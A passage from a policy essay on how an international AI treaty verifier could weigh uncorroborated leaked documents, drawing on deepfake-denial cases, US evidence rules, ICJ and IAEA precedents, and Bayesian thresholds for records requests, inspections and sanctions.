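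Warnings also appear to make people more sceptical of genuine material. *Generative AI Decreases Believability* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found that information about generative AI lowered people's belief in news. Listeners also now mistake genuine speech for fake more often than they did in 2021.

Political loyalty also affects whether people believe a recording is real. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), participants often mistook authentic scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician belonged to their own party. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Only 10.3% of comments touched on the use of AI, and people mostly judged the recording by whether it fitted their political views. An accused state's allies may likewise accept its denial whatever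 the evidence. Neutral governments and the verifier's own analysts may be harder to persuade, but none of these experiments tested officials.

### Genuine recordings that people called fake

At the end of 2018, Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been out of public view for months after an illness. Opponents called it a deepfake, and Schiff and colleagues write that the allegation helped spur a failed coup. Later forensic analyses found no proof of manipulation, but Bongo's return to public life was more convincing evidence that he was alive.

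In 2023, Tesla's lawyers questioned the authenticity of a video in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The family's lawyers had cited a 2016 video interview in which Elon Musk praised the safety of the company's driving software. Tesla replied that Musk could not remember the details and was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called this argument deeply troubling and proposed that Musk answer questions about the recording under oath. Musk had given the interview in front of a conference audience, and the video had been online since 2016, before convincing deepfakes were widely available. *«Είναι AI»* (Vlachakis, 2026) includes the case among examples of genuine videos dismissed as AI.

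In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and several news organisations had photographed and filmed them.

In each case, the best evidence of authenticity came from outside the disputed file. Such evidence is harder to find for a leaked chat log, which has no audience and no earlier publication. Answering doubts about a video with another video is weaker still. In March 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted what *The New York Times* called a "proof of life" video, according to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*. Anyone who thought the earlier footage was fake could say the same of the new video.

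Some denials are too vague to check. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, objects that Macron did not say which images were fake. Some may well have been, but because he did not identify them, his accusation also casts doubt on the genuine images.

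### Preparing to deny

All these denials came after the recordings were public. A violator can also prepare before anything leaks by making its genuine records easier to disown.

The simplest way for a violator to prepare to deny a leak is to keep no signatures or logs. *Synchronic Web Digital Identity* (2025) describes the loss of plausible deniability as the one unavoidable theoretical drawback of its system for signed records. A violator has more to lose from signing than an honest developer, because it cannot later disown a signed record. Leaving records unsigned also has a disadvantage for the violator, since its own staff cannot easily detect tampering or impersonation. Where signing is voluntary, honest developers may also skip it to save money, so a lack of signatures is weak evidence of guilt. If the treaty requires logs, their absence is itself a violation, and the violator can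 no longer avoid signing without legal risk.

A violator can also release obvious fakes alongside a real leak. Suppose a genuine memo appears online, and the accused party anonymously posts nine crude imitations. Journalists expose the nine, and many readers assume that the real memo is fake too. The forgeries in the Macron leak cast doubt on the genuine emails in the same way. The main risk for the violator is that investigators trace the imitations to it, which would suggest that it had something to hide. The tactic works best on people who judge the files as a group, while a verifier that examines each file separately mainly loses time.

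The third method is to plant errors in sensitive files, such as wrong dates or inconsistent chip counts, so that a leaked copy looks forged. Staff who rely on the files may then make mistakes, and everyone who knows which numbers to ignore is another potential witness. Innocent organisations also have reasons to plant false material. Macron's digital director said that the 2017 campaign had filled decoy accounts with false documents to waste hackers' time.

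Salting can reverse the meaning of a failed consistency check. In the earlier example, 5% of genuine configurations and 10% of forged ones failed, so a failure made forgery more likely. If violators salted half their files, and salted files always failed, 52.5% of genuine leaks would fail. A failure would then raise the probability that a leak is genuine from 50% to 84%. The verifier will rarely know how common salting is, so it should not dismiss a leak because of a few errors.

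Actions are harder to disown than documents. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for deniability. Roughly, anything the recipient might reasonably do after reading a secret message must also be reasonable for someone who has only the other, innocent information. Buying 16,000 chips may fit a developer's public plans for permitted work, but those plans wouldn't explain buying them through shell companies and installing them in an undeclared building. If the developer called the leaked purchase order a fake, it would still have to account for the building.

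### What a refusal to open the records shows

An accused party can do more than deny a leak. If a memo alleges a secret training run on a certain cluster in March, an innocent developer can show the verifier the cluster's records for that month. A guilty one would have to reveal the run or forge the records. The offer is therefore a costly signal, and a refusal counts against the accused party:

odds of guilt after a refusal = prior odds × (share of guilty parties that refuse / share of innocent parties that refuse).

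Suppose the probability of guilt is 20% before the verifier asks, and 95% of guilty parties refuse. The table shows how much the probability of guilt after a refusal depends on the share of innocent parties who also refuse. All these shares are assumptions.

| Innocent parties that refuse | Probability of guilt after a refusal | Probability of guilt after the party opens its records |
|---|---|---|
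| 5% | 83% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 54% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 28% | 3.0% |

Innocent parties often have good reasons to refuse to open their records after a leak. The records may reveal better algorithms, the terms of a chip contract or weaknesses in a data centre's security, and some of the verifier's staff may come from a rival state. A party that opens its records after every leak also gives its rivals a reason to plant more fake ones.

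A verifier or a government can badly misread a lack of cooperation. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials took Iraq's incomplete cooperation with inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Saddam Hussein had left others unsure whether he had them, partly to deter Iran. For a military AI project, the bottom row of the table is therefore probably more realistic than the top one.

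Opening the records remains strong evidence of innocence in every row, provided the accused party cannot substitute a false set. The verifier should therefore put most of its effort into making it safe for innocent parties to open them. To reduce what they have to reveal, it can request one month's records for one cluster, ask for a few entries from a committed log, or examine the data on a sealed computer that both sides trust. If most innocent parties would accept such a limited request, refusing it becomes much more suspicious.

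### Rules that reduce or increase the dividend

A treaty might seem to need a rule that unsigned files count for nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula that helps to explain why this would be a mistake. For an unsigned recording that has passed a detector, the probability that it is genuine is

(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)].

Here π is the share of recordings that are synthetic, c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, f is the detector's false positive rate and s is the share of fakes it catches. The formula assumes that forgers cannot produce a valid signature. With π = 30%, f = 5% and s = 90%, an unsigned recording that the detector does not flag has a 96% chance of being genuine if nobody signs. If 90% of genuine recordings carry signatures, the chance falls to 69%, because most people with genuine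 recordings would have signed them.

That reasoning applies to politicians who want people to believe their campaign videos, but not to employees, who can seldom sign what they leak. The verifier should therefore set c to the share of genuine leakers who can supply a signature. If that share is 10%, an unsigned leak with the same detector result has a 95% probability of being genuine. A verifier that used the 90% figure for the general public would badly underestimate that probability.

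If verifiers treated every unsigned file as worthless, a violator could discredit almost anything its employees leaked by banning cameras and no longer signing its documents. The rule would protect innocent parties from many crude forgeries, but an intelligence service might still use a compromised device to sign a fake. Dashti argues that missing credentials should ordinarily count neither for nor against a file, which is a better starting point for leaks.

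Mandatory logs reduce the liar's dividend because a leaked file that matches a log is very hard to disown. Records held by outsiders, such as chip deliveries and electricity use, have a similar effect even if the accused party keeps no logs. But if a procedure lets the accused party decide whether its own documents are genuine, that party keeps the full dividend.

The verifier can also insist that a denial be specific. Dashti would require a party challenging a file in court to give reasons specific to that file, not just point out that AI can make fakes. Under a treaty, the accused party could say that the cluster had 4,000 chips in March, not 16,000, and the verifier could check that figure against delivery records. An innocent party would lose some secrecy this way, so the treaty should let it give the true number to the verifier in confidence.

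Denials can also endanger the leaker. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) warns that people may have to disclose raw sensor data or location traces to rebut a claim that their evidence is a deepfake. If the leaker has to answer every denial, the accused party can keep denying until the answers reveal who sent the files. The verifier should therefore question the accused party and outside sources first, and ask the leaker for more only if that fails.

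## Rules of evidence for material that may be machine-made

For three years, the committee that drafts evidence rules for American federal courts has been considering what people should have to show when they claim that evidence is a deepfake. Like a court, a treaty verifier must decide who has to prove that a document is genuine, how strong the proof must be, and who must hand over the records needed to check it.

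### What American courts require today

Before a jury can see a memo, the party offering it must authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the threshold in Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence as low. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the memo genuine. A judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that the memo is genuine may therefore have to admit it and let the jury decide. Testimony from someone who knows the document is normally enough to authenticate it.

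Some items need no such witness. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) has allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a copy of digital data matches the original, usually because the two have the same hash. The certificate replaces an expert's testimony in court, but it shows only that the copy is accurate. If a forger puts an invented chat log on a phone, a certified copy of the phone will contain that log too.

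China's courts have a related rule for hashes lodged in advance. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules for online litigation, in force since August 2021, a party can store a record on a blockchain, a shared log that is hard to change. If a technical check shows that the record still matches, the court may find that nobody has altered it since. The other side can rebut this, or argue that the record was already false when it was stored. A US-China treaty that gave weight to committed records would build on a practice that courts in both countries already accept.

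Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. This works because courts can discipline lawyers, which nobody can do to an anonymous leaker.

### A rule for AI output and a rule for suspected fakes

Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's opinion on whether two works of art are similar. If a party offers such evidence without an expert witness, it would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, which require sufficient data, reliable methods and a reliable application to the case. In a dispute over a leak, the rule would most obviously apply to a detector's score. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, but nobody has published such a test of detectors on training configurations.

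The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After mixed comments, the committee revised the text in May 2026 so that the party would ordinarily need an expert after all, and postponed further action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

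Draft Rule 901(c) covers evidence that one side calls genuine and the other calls an AI fake. It has two steps:

- The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, at least in part.
- If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

A bare claim that an item is a deepfake would fail at the first step. At the second step, testimony from a witness who recognises the item would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can deceive an honest witness. The challenger would also have to give notice before the trial.

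The committee has held this draft in reserve since 2025 so that it could act quickly if deepfakes became common. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the committee's latest discussion, in Boston on 15 October 2026. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not expect any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. Neither rule is in force or out for public comment. The *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules* (2026) from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Georgia lists 104 and 902 as the only evidence rules in the current comment period, which runs until February 2027. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

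Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge under Rule 901(c). They are missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits or compression, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the item, faults in sound or synchronisation, known use of generative AI by the party offering the item, and independent evidence that contradicts the item.

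The list may suit a lawsuit between two companies, but it would be dangerous in a treaty. An employee who photographs a chat log, sends the picture through a messaging app and has a model translate the text could meet five of the eight conditions without forging anything. If 90% of genuine leaks and 95% of forged ones lack the original file, its absence raises the probability of forgery only from 50% to 51%. A verifier should give far more weight to independent evidence that contradicts the leak.

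### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

In one well-documented case, a court detected AI-made testimony without a special rule for such evidence. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who represented themselves in a Californian housing dispute, asked the court in March 2025 to rule in their favour without a trial. Their exhibits included videos in which a witness, Geri Haas, seemed to support them.

Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected nine of the exhibits. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that she compared two of the videos with a third that appeared to show the real Haas. The accent, pauses and gestures differed, the mouth did not match the words, and the picture looped. A photograph supposedly from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

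The chat logs are closer to insider evidence. The plaintiffs said one came from Instagram and the other from a group chat on Zoom, but both had the same menu bar. According to Berman, who quotes the order at length, the judge also found metadata that cameras do not usually record, such as a copyright claim.

In June, Maridol Mendones told the court that some of the witnesses were dead or that she could not reach them. The judge then ordered both plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. Mendones replied that the Haas videos did involve AI but that Haas had supplied them. The judge did not believe this, partly because the metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus, which cannot run Apple's AI features. That argument is weak, because someone could have made the video with other software on another device. The comparison with the third video was much better evidence.

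On 9 September the judge dismissed the case permanently. She considered excluding the fakes instead but thought that others might slip through. She wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine the remaining suspicious exhibits. In November she refused to reconsider, according to Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

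These were crude fakes, so the case does not show that judges can catch good ones. Tan and colleagues found that laypeople do no better than chance at spotting photographs made by the strongest image generators. The judge also had three advantages that a treaty verifier would lack. She knew who had supplied the evidence, could question them under oath, and could deny them something they wanted.

### States before the International Court of Justice

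The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, is a closer model for a treaty body. It has no jury and almost no rules that exclude evidence. The judges admit nearly everything and then decide how much weight to give it.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court held that press reports derived from a single source carry no more weight than that source, however many there are. It gave weight to witnesses with nothing to gain or lose from the outcome, and to officials' statements that harmed their own state's case. In a 2005 judgment on Uganda's military activities in the Congo, it was cautious about material prepared specially for the case and preferred records made at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge.

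A verifier could adopt most of these preferences unchanged. The rule about press reports would protect it against Storm-1516, whose websites repeat one invented story many times. But the preference for statements against a state's own interest is safe only after the document has been authenticated by other means, because a forger would naturally write a memo in which the accused party admits guilt.

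*Qatar v. Bahrain*, a dispute over the Hawar Islands and other territory, is the court's best-known case involving suspected forgery. Qatar supported its claims with 82 historical documents that Bahrain challenged as forgeries in September 1997. The court asked Qatar to report on their authenticity by the end of September 1998. Qatar's own experts disagreed about whether the documents were physically authentic, and Qatar announced that it would disregard all 82.

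The court recorded this decision in February 1999 and went on with the case. In 2001 it awarded the islands to Bahrain, relying on a 1939 British decision. It never ruled on whether the documents were forged or who had made them. Yves Fortier, the judge Bahrain appointed for the case, objected that the court should have done more than recount the parties' letters about the documents.

The withdrawal saved the court a long argument about ink and seals, but it would be a poor precedent for planted reports. If an accuser can withdraw a forgery without consequences, it has little to lose by submitting one, and the forgery may already have led to an inspection. A treaty should let a state withdraw disputed evidence but require the verifier to finish investigating its origin.

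The ICJ has also dealt with evidence that only the accused state could obtain. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, and Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory. The court therefore allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". In the same case, Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. A treaty body could follow both parts of the judgment by accepting delivery records and electricity data when it cannot enter a data centre, and by recognising that innocent states also keep secrets.

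### Guidance for investigators

The most widely used guidance on handling online evidence is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2020. It tells investigators to save an item with its web address and surrounding page, note the time, compute a hash and log everyone who handles the file. They should then assess the source, metadata and content separately.

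The protocol covers publicly available material, so it does not address a confidential leak directly, but its preservation steps still apply. If the verifier computes a hash when the file arrives, it can show later that it did not alter the file. Logging everyone who handles a leak may help the accused party find the leaker, a risk that investigators of public videos seldom face. The verifier should keep the sender's identity in a separate, sealed record.

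In 2022 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the EU agency Eurojust issued guidelines for civil society groups that document international crimes. The guidelines give similar advice on preserving originals and strongly emphasize avoiding harm to the people who provide information. The ICC's judges weigh how much an item proves against the unfairness it might cause, and the court's rules forbid them to make corroboration a legal requirement. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that Canada's judges received their own guidance in October 2026, with checklists for acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence. All of this is advice on method and does not specify how sure a decision-maker has to be.

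### Burdens and standards compared

| Forum | Who has to prove it | How convincingly | Who can compel records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court, Rule 901 | The party offering the item | A reasonable jury could find it genuine | The court, by subpoena |
| US federal court, draft Rule 901(c) | First the challenger, then the party offering the item | Enough to support a finding of fabrication, then more likely than not authentic | The court, by subpoena |
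| ICJ | Usually the state that asserts a fact | No fixed standard, but "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges | The court can only request them and note a refusal |
| ICC | The prosecutor | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | States that are obliged to cooperate |

The courts' ordinary standard, "more likely than not", is the right threshold for a verifier only if acting on a false report and dismissing a true one do equal harm. In the earlier example, a probability of about 9% was enough to justify an inspection, so a verifier that waited for the courts' standard to be met would miss many violations. If punishing an innocent state is 19 times as harmful as letting a guilty one go unpunished, the threshold for punishment is 95%, close to what many people understand by "beyond reasonable doubt".

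A treaty needs more than one standard of proof for leaks. The International Court of Justice's practice of requiring stronger proof for graver charges is a better model than Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which sets only a threshold for letting a jury see the item.

### Without subpoenas, oaths or time

Several court rules work poorly without a court's powers. Draft Rule 901(c) can reasonably require the party offering an item to prove that it is authentic, because that party can subpoena server records and call witnesses, but a leaker can't do either. Under a treaty, the accused party usually has the records, so requiring whoever relies on a leak to prove that it is authentic would reward a violator for withholding those records.

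Oaths matter because lying under oath has consequences. In a federal case in Texas, *United States v. Hernandez*, a confidential informant gave prosecutors fabricated audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the charges without explanation, and the fabrication became public only when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice in January 2026, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The case is the nearest American parallel to a planted report. The fabrication succeeded for a time even though the informant was known to the government and risked prison, whereas a foreign intelligence officer who writes to a treaty mailbox risks almost nothing.

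The third problem is that these procedures are slow. The Mendones case took six months from the plaintiffs' motion to the dismissal, and Qatar had a year to respond to Bahrain's challenge. The training run in the earlier example would take about 132 days, so a violator could finish it during either procedure. The notice requirement in Rule 901(c) is fair in a trial, but in treaty verification the accused party could use the notice period to move equipment.

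The first step of Rule 901(c) still works despite these differences. No subpoena is needed to ask an accused state for specific evidence of fabrication, and the state is well placed to supply some, such as a log entry that contradicts the leaked file. The certified hash also still works, since the verifier can compute it alone.

### Whether deepfakes need rules of their own

Survey data so far support critics of special rules. In early 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges, and 931 replied. Only 15, or 1.6%, reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The committee gave the scarcity of cases as its main reason for waiting. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association objects to Rule 707 as redundant because the rules on expert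 testimony already cover computer analysis.

Courts can already stop baseless claims of forgery. Furman's report cites a case in which a judge refused to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in evidence. In another, a court overturned a verdict after a defence lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

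A new procedure lets a party that wants delay request another hearing. It also requires a definition of AI, and the committee has not decided whether Rule 901(c) should cover all AI or only generative AI. This distinction would be harmful in a treaty. A memo typed by hand can be just as false as one written by a model, and an accused party should not have to prove which tool the forger used.

Matthewman argues, to the contrary, in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* that the current rules cannot cope with what is coming. The survey does not refute this, because it counted challenges and so missed every fake that nobody questioned. It also covered pictures and recordings, while most insider evidence is text. The committee learned of the Texas fabrication only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

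For American courts, keeping a draft rule ready while waiting for more cases is a defensible compromise, because judges can use their existing powers in the meantime. A new treaty body would have no such powers or case law, so it needs written rules from the start. Those rules should apply to forgery of any kind, require anyone who alleges it to give reasons, and set a deadline for answering the allegation.

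## What an uncorroborated digital leak should set in motion

An uncorroborated leaked file should open an inquiry, but it should not count as proof of a violation. The verifier may use the file as grounds to ask questions, request records and look for outside evidence, but not to punish anyone.

### One file and two decisions

This rule follows from the earlier threshold for acting, p / (1 − p) > F / M. Here p is the probability that the accused party broke the treaty, F is the harm a response does to an innocent party, and M is the harm the response prevents if the party is guilty.

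The leaked training configuration from the earlier example had a 67% probability of being genuine after it passed a consistency test. If half of genuine files like it describe runs that the verifier had approved or plans that the developer dropped, the probability of a violation is about 33%, ignoring the chance that the party is cheating even though the file is forged.

The verifier could ask for one month's records from one cluster. Let the harm of a needless request be 1 and the harm of an undetected violation be 100. If such requests expose half of all violations, each request made when there is a violation prevents a harm of 50 on average. F/M is then 1/50, and the request is worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above 2%. Even if the request did ten times as much harm to an innocent party, the threshold would be only 17%.

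Immediate sanctions are harder to justify when a quick inquiry is possible. Suppose sanctions would do a harm of 190 to an innocent state. If the verifier can investigate for a few weeks and propose sanctions afterwards, immediate sanctions prevent only the harm of those weeks, say 10. F/M is then 19, and the threshold is 95%. If no further inquiry were possible, M might be 100 and the threshold 66%.

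More work on the file itself cannot raise the probability of a violation from 33% to 95%. Even if the verifier became certain that the file was genuine, the probability would rise only to 50%, because half of genuine files like this one are innocent. Raising it further requires evidence of what the chips did. Authenticating a memo that openly describes a completed violation would raise the probability above 50%, but a forger would also choose to write that kind of memo.

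### Steps between a question and a penalty

Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The mildest is a request for clarification, which a standing commission of experts could handle. If that fails, the verifier can start a focused investigation, sampling more chips, interviewing more employees or assigning more analysts and satellites to the suspect organisation. Baker and colleagues expect the burden of such investigations to make the accused party more careful, so that fewer ambiguities arise, but an innocent developer cannot prevent a planted report by being careful.

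If doubts remain, the verifier can let its compliance tests reveal more detail, have more of the developer's employees check its declarations, and eventually read the code. Starting with employees works well after a leak, because the verifier doesn't have to mention the leak to them.

In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the accused party switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the inquiry. At €2 per chip-hour, idling 16,000 chips for two weeks would waste about €11 million of computing time. If one leaked report could trigger such a pause, rivals would have a reason to plant a false one. The pause also would not affect a secret data centre. The verifier should therefore have evidence from outside the leak before it demands a pause.

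Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, which would work badly for leaks. Enforcing states would impose part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, to deter a violator from splitting a large violation into many ambiguous ones. This makes sense if the accused state causes the ambiguity. But if every unresolved leak brought a tenth of a penalty, ten forged files would add up to a full penalty against an innocent state.

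### What existing treaties accept as grounds

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when a state's information and explanations are inadequate, so it does not first have to prove that an outsider's document is genuine. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA called for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence from other states about undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

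Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any state party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another state party. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in that decision.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, allows an inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 council members approve it, according to the text reproduced in New Zealand Legislation's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999* (1999). An abstention therefore makes an inspection less likely under this treaty, whereas it helps one go ahead under the chemical convention.

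The test-ban treaty also rules out a request based only on a leaked document. A request must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, technical information from a state's own satellites and other sensors, or both. This is reasonable for nuclear explosions because sensors can detect the shaking they cause in the ground. But outside sensors may not detect a training run in an ordinary commercial building, so an AI treaty with the same rule would miss many of the violations that only insiders can see.

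| | Chemical convention | Test-ban treaty | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a question | 10 days | 48 hours | 5 days |
| Grounds for an inspection | All appropriate information behind the concern | Monitoring or other technical data | "Credible information" |
| Council vote | Three-quarters to stop it | 30 of 51 to start it | Consensus to start it |
| Speed | At least 12 hours' notice | Arrival within 6 days of the request | Access within 24 hours of the council's call |
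| Sanction for an abusive request | Possibly the costs | Costs, loss of the right to request, loss of a council seat | None specified |

Scher and colleagues modelled the draft AI treaty's inspections on the chemical convention but changed the voting rule. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and since it decides by consensus, each could block any inspection of its own sites. Copying the chemical convention's rule would not help, because excluding the accuser and the accused would often leave nobody to vote, so somebody else has to decide. Scher suggests one possibility in a proposal for international search warrants, which would need approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent.

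The draft's inspection article doesn't define "credible information". A workable test is whether the report includes something the verifier can check, such as a site, a cluster or a date, and whether it has passed the easiest checks. The verifier should not already have to believe the report for it to count as credible.

The same article protects people who "in good faith" provide credible information about actual, attempted or planned violations. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, as well as relatives at risk. It bans retaliation, cancels non-disclosure agreements that would prevent a report, and requires states to offer asylum. Protection would be more secure if it depended on good faith alone, because an employee who unknowingly passes on a file planted by a foreign intelligence service has acted in good faith, even if the verifier later decides that the information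 was not credible.

Another clause could undo the protection by requiring the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The body must also protect the identity of its sources, but a file can identify its source even if it contains no name. An employee of a Chinese developer who sent the body a memo would in effect be sending it to the Chinese government. The draft needs an exception for material from insiders.

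### The documents that Iran called forged

The IAEA has already spent years on a disputed leak. In 2005 it learned of documents from a member state that seemed to describe nuclear weapons research in Iran. The agency called them the "alleged studies documentation". They came to more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, covering a uranium project known as "green salt", tests of high explosives, and the redesign of a missile's re-entry vehicle for a new payload.

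The agency shared some of the material with Iran between February and May 2008 and asked for explanations. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names of people, places and organisations. The assessment focused on faults in form and format, and dismissed the allegations as based on forgeries. An Iranian response in Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* also says that the evidence was only an electronic file, that neither Iran nor the agency had seen originals, and that the United States had opposed an independent examination.

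The agency questioned the member state about its forensic work and its underlying sources. By November 2011 it had also collected other evidence:

- More than ten member states had supplied information, including financial records, procurement data and details of travel by people said to be involved.
- Inspectors had interviewed several people, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that had supplied Iran with nuclear technology.
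- The agency had its own satellite images, published research and inspection results.
- It had established by three separate routes, including a meeting with the man himself, that a foreign explosives expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

The agency judged the information "overall, credible", citing its variety of independent sources and its consistency in technical content, people and dates.

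This evidence varies in strength. The ten governments may not be independent sources, because allies often share intelligence. The expert's presence in Iran is well supported, but he was ostensibly there to help make tiny industrial diamonds, so it proves only that Iran had an opportunity, not that it had a weapons programme. In May 2008 the agency could not show Iran a link between the uranium project and the missile project, but it later saw documents that supplied one. These may well be genuine, but documents that fill a known gap deserve extra suspicion, because a forger who had heard of the gap would try to fill it.

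The agency's own leaders seem to have disagreed about some of the material. Former inspector Robert Kelley said that Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general until 2009, did not find one later document credible (Common Dreams, 2014). The document, a two-page plan for work on a neutron initiator, a part that starts the chain reaction in a bomb, had no chain of custody, identifiable source or official markings. The lack of a chain of custody or an identifiable source would be just as strong an objection today, but official markings would be a poor test because an image model can add them in seconds.

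Porter argues that the agency reversed the burden of proof by demanding that Iran show the documents were fabricated. This criticism is fair if the agency treated a failure to prove forgery as evidence of guilt. But a verifier can ask an accused party to explain a missile design without first authenticating the drawing that prompted the question.

In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. The Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* says that on most of the 12 disputed issues the agency merely repeated its 2011 evidence. The IAEA's 2015 conclusion is therefore not a second, independent confirmation of the documents.

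The inquiry took ten years, which is far too long for an AI treaty. However, some of the agency's findings about Iran would stand even if all the alleged studies documents were false. It had confirmed in 2003 and 2004, through its own work, that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities.

### What a forger would have to control

One forger can produce a thousand consistent pages, so the verifier should rank corroboration by what a forger would have to control to fake it, not by its volume.

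| Support for the leak | What a forger must control | How it can still mislead | Strongest response it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that is plausible and consistent | A capable language model | It reveals almost nothing about the file's origin | A records request |
| A valid signature | A secret key, an account or a device | The signed content may be false or staged | A focused investigation |
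| A matching record that an outsider held before the leak | The outsider's archive, or the record before it was lodged | The forger may have copied public data or planted the record early | An inspection, if the record was not public |
| Physical facts, such as a building or its power use | Construction, chips or the grid operator's meters | They show what a site could do, not what it did | An inspection |
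| Several people with first-hand knowledge | Each of them separately | Someone may have coached or deceived them all | An inspection, or a pause if physical facts agree |

The last column is a judgement, and a strong case in one row can outweigh a weak case further down. A match with a secret log, for example, is better evidence than testimony from two colleagues who have heard the same rumour.

No single row justifies sanctions. At a 33% probability of a violation, the odds are 1 to 2, and the evidence has to multiply them by 38 to reach the 95% threshold. Suppose that electricity data and an employee's testimony are each eight times as likely if the accused party is guilty as if it is innocent. If the two are independent, together they multiply the odds by 64, raising the probability to 97%. If one forger could have arranged both, the factor may be little more than 8 and the probability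 about 80%, which is enough for an inspection but not for sanctions.

Several engineers could sincerely believe in a secret training run because they all saw the same forged memo. Interviewers should therefore ask each witness what they did and saw firsthand, and treat anything they only read as part of the original leak.

### Floods and quotas

Even a low threshold for opening an inquiry gives a verifier's staff some protection against a flood of reports, because p, the probability that a new report reveals a violation, falls as forgeries multiply. If only 5 of 505 reports are genuine and half of those show a violation, p is 0.5%, which is below the 2% needed for a records request. For a report that passes the consistency test described earlier, p rises to about 4%, which is high enough.

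Even so, about 54 reports a month would pass, and a separate request for each would overwhelm both sides. The verifier could instead combine the month's allegations against one party into a single request covering every cluster named, plus a few that nobody mentioned. This costs less and makes it harder to work out who reported what. The verifier can check reports that give coordinates first, since a satellite picture may settle them for less than the cost of an analyst's day.

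Inspections need a firmer limit. The draft AI treaty allows at most 20 a year in each party's territory, unless the council agrees to change the number. This protects an innocent party from unlimited inspections, but a violator could use up the quota by planting false reports about its own harmless sites. The verifier should therefore reserve part of the quota for allegations backed by physical evidence or independent witnesses, which are harder to fake in bulk. Capping the inspections each accuser can request would also limit harassment without letting the accused party exhaust the total.

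### Inspections as espionage or harassment

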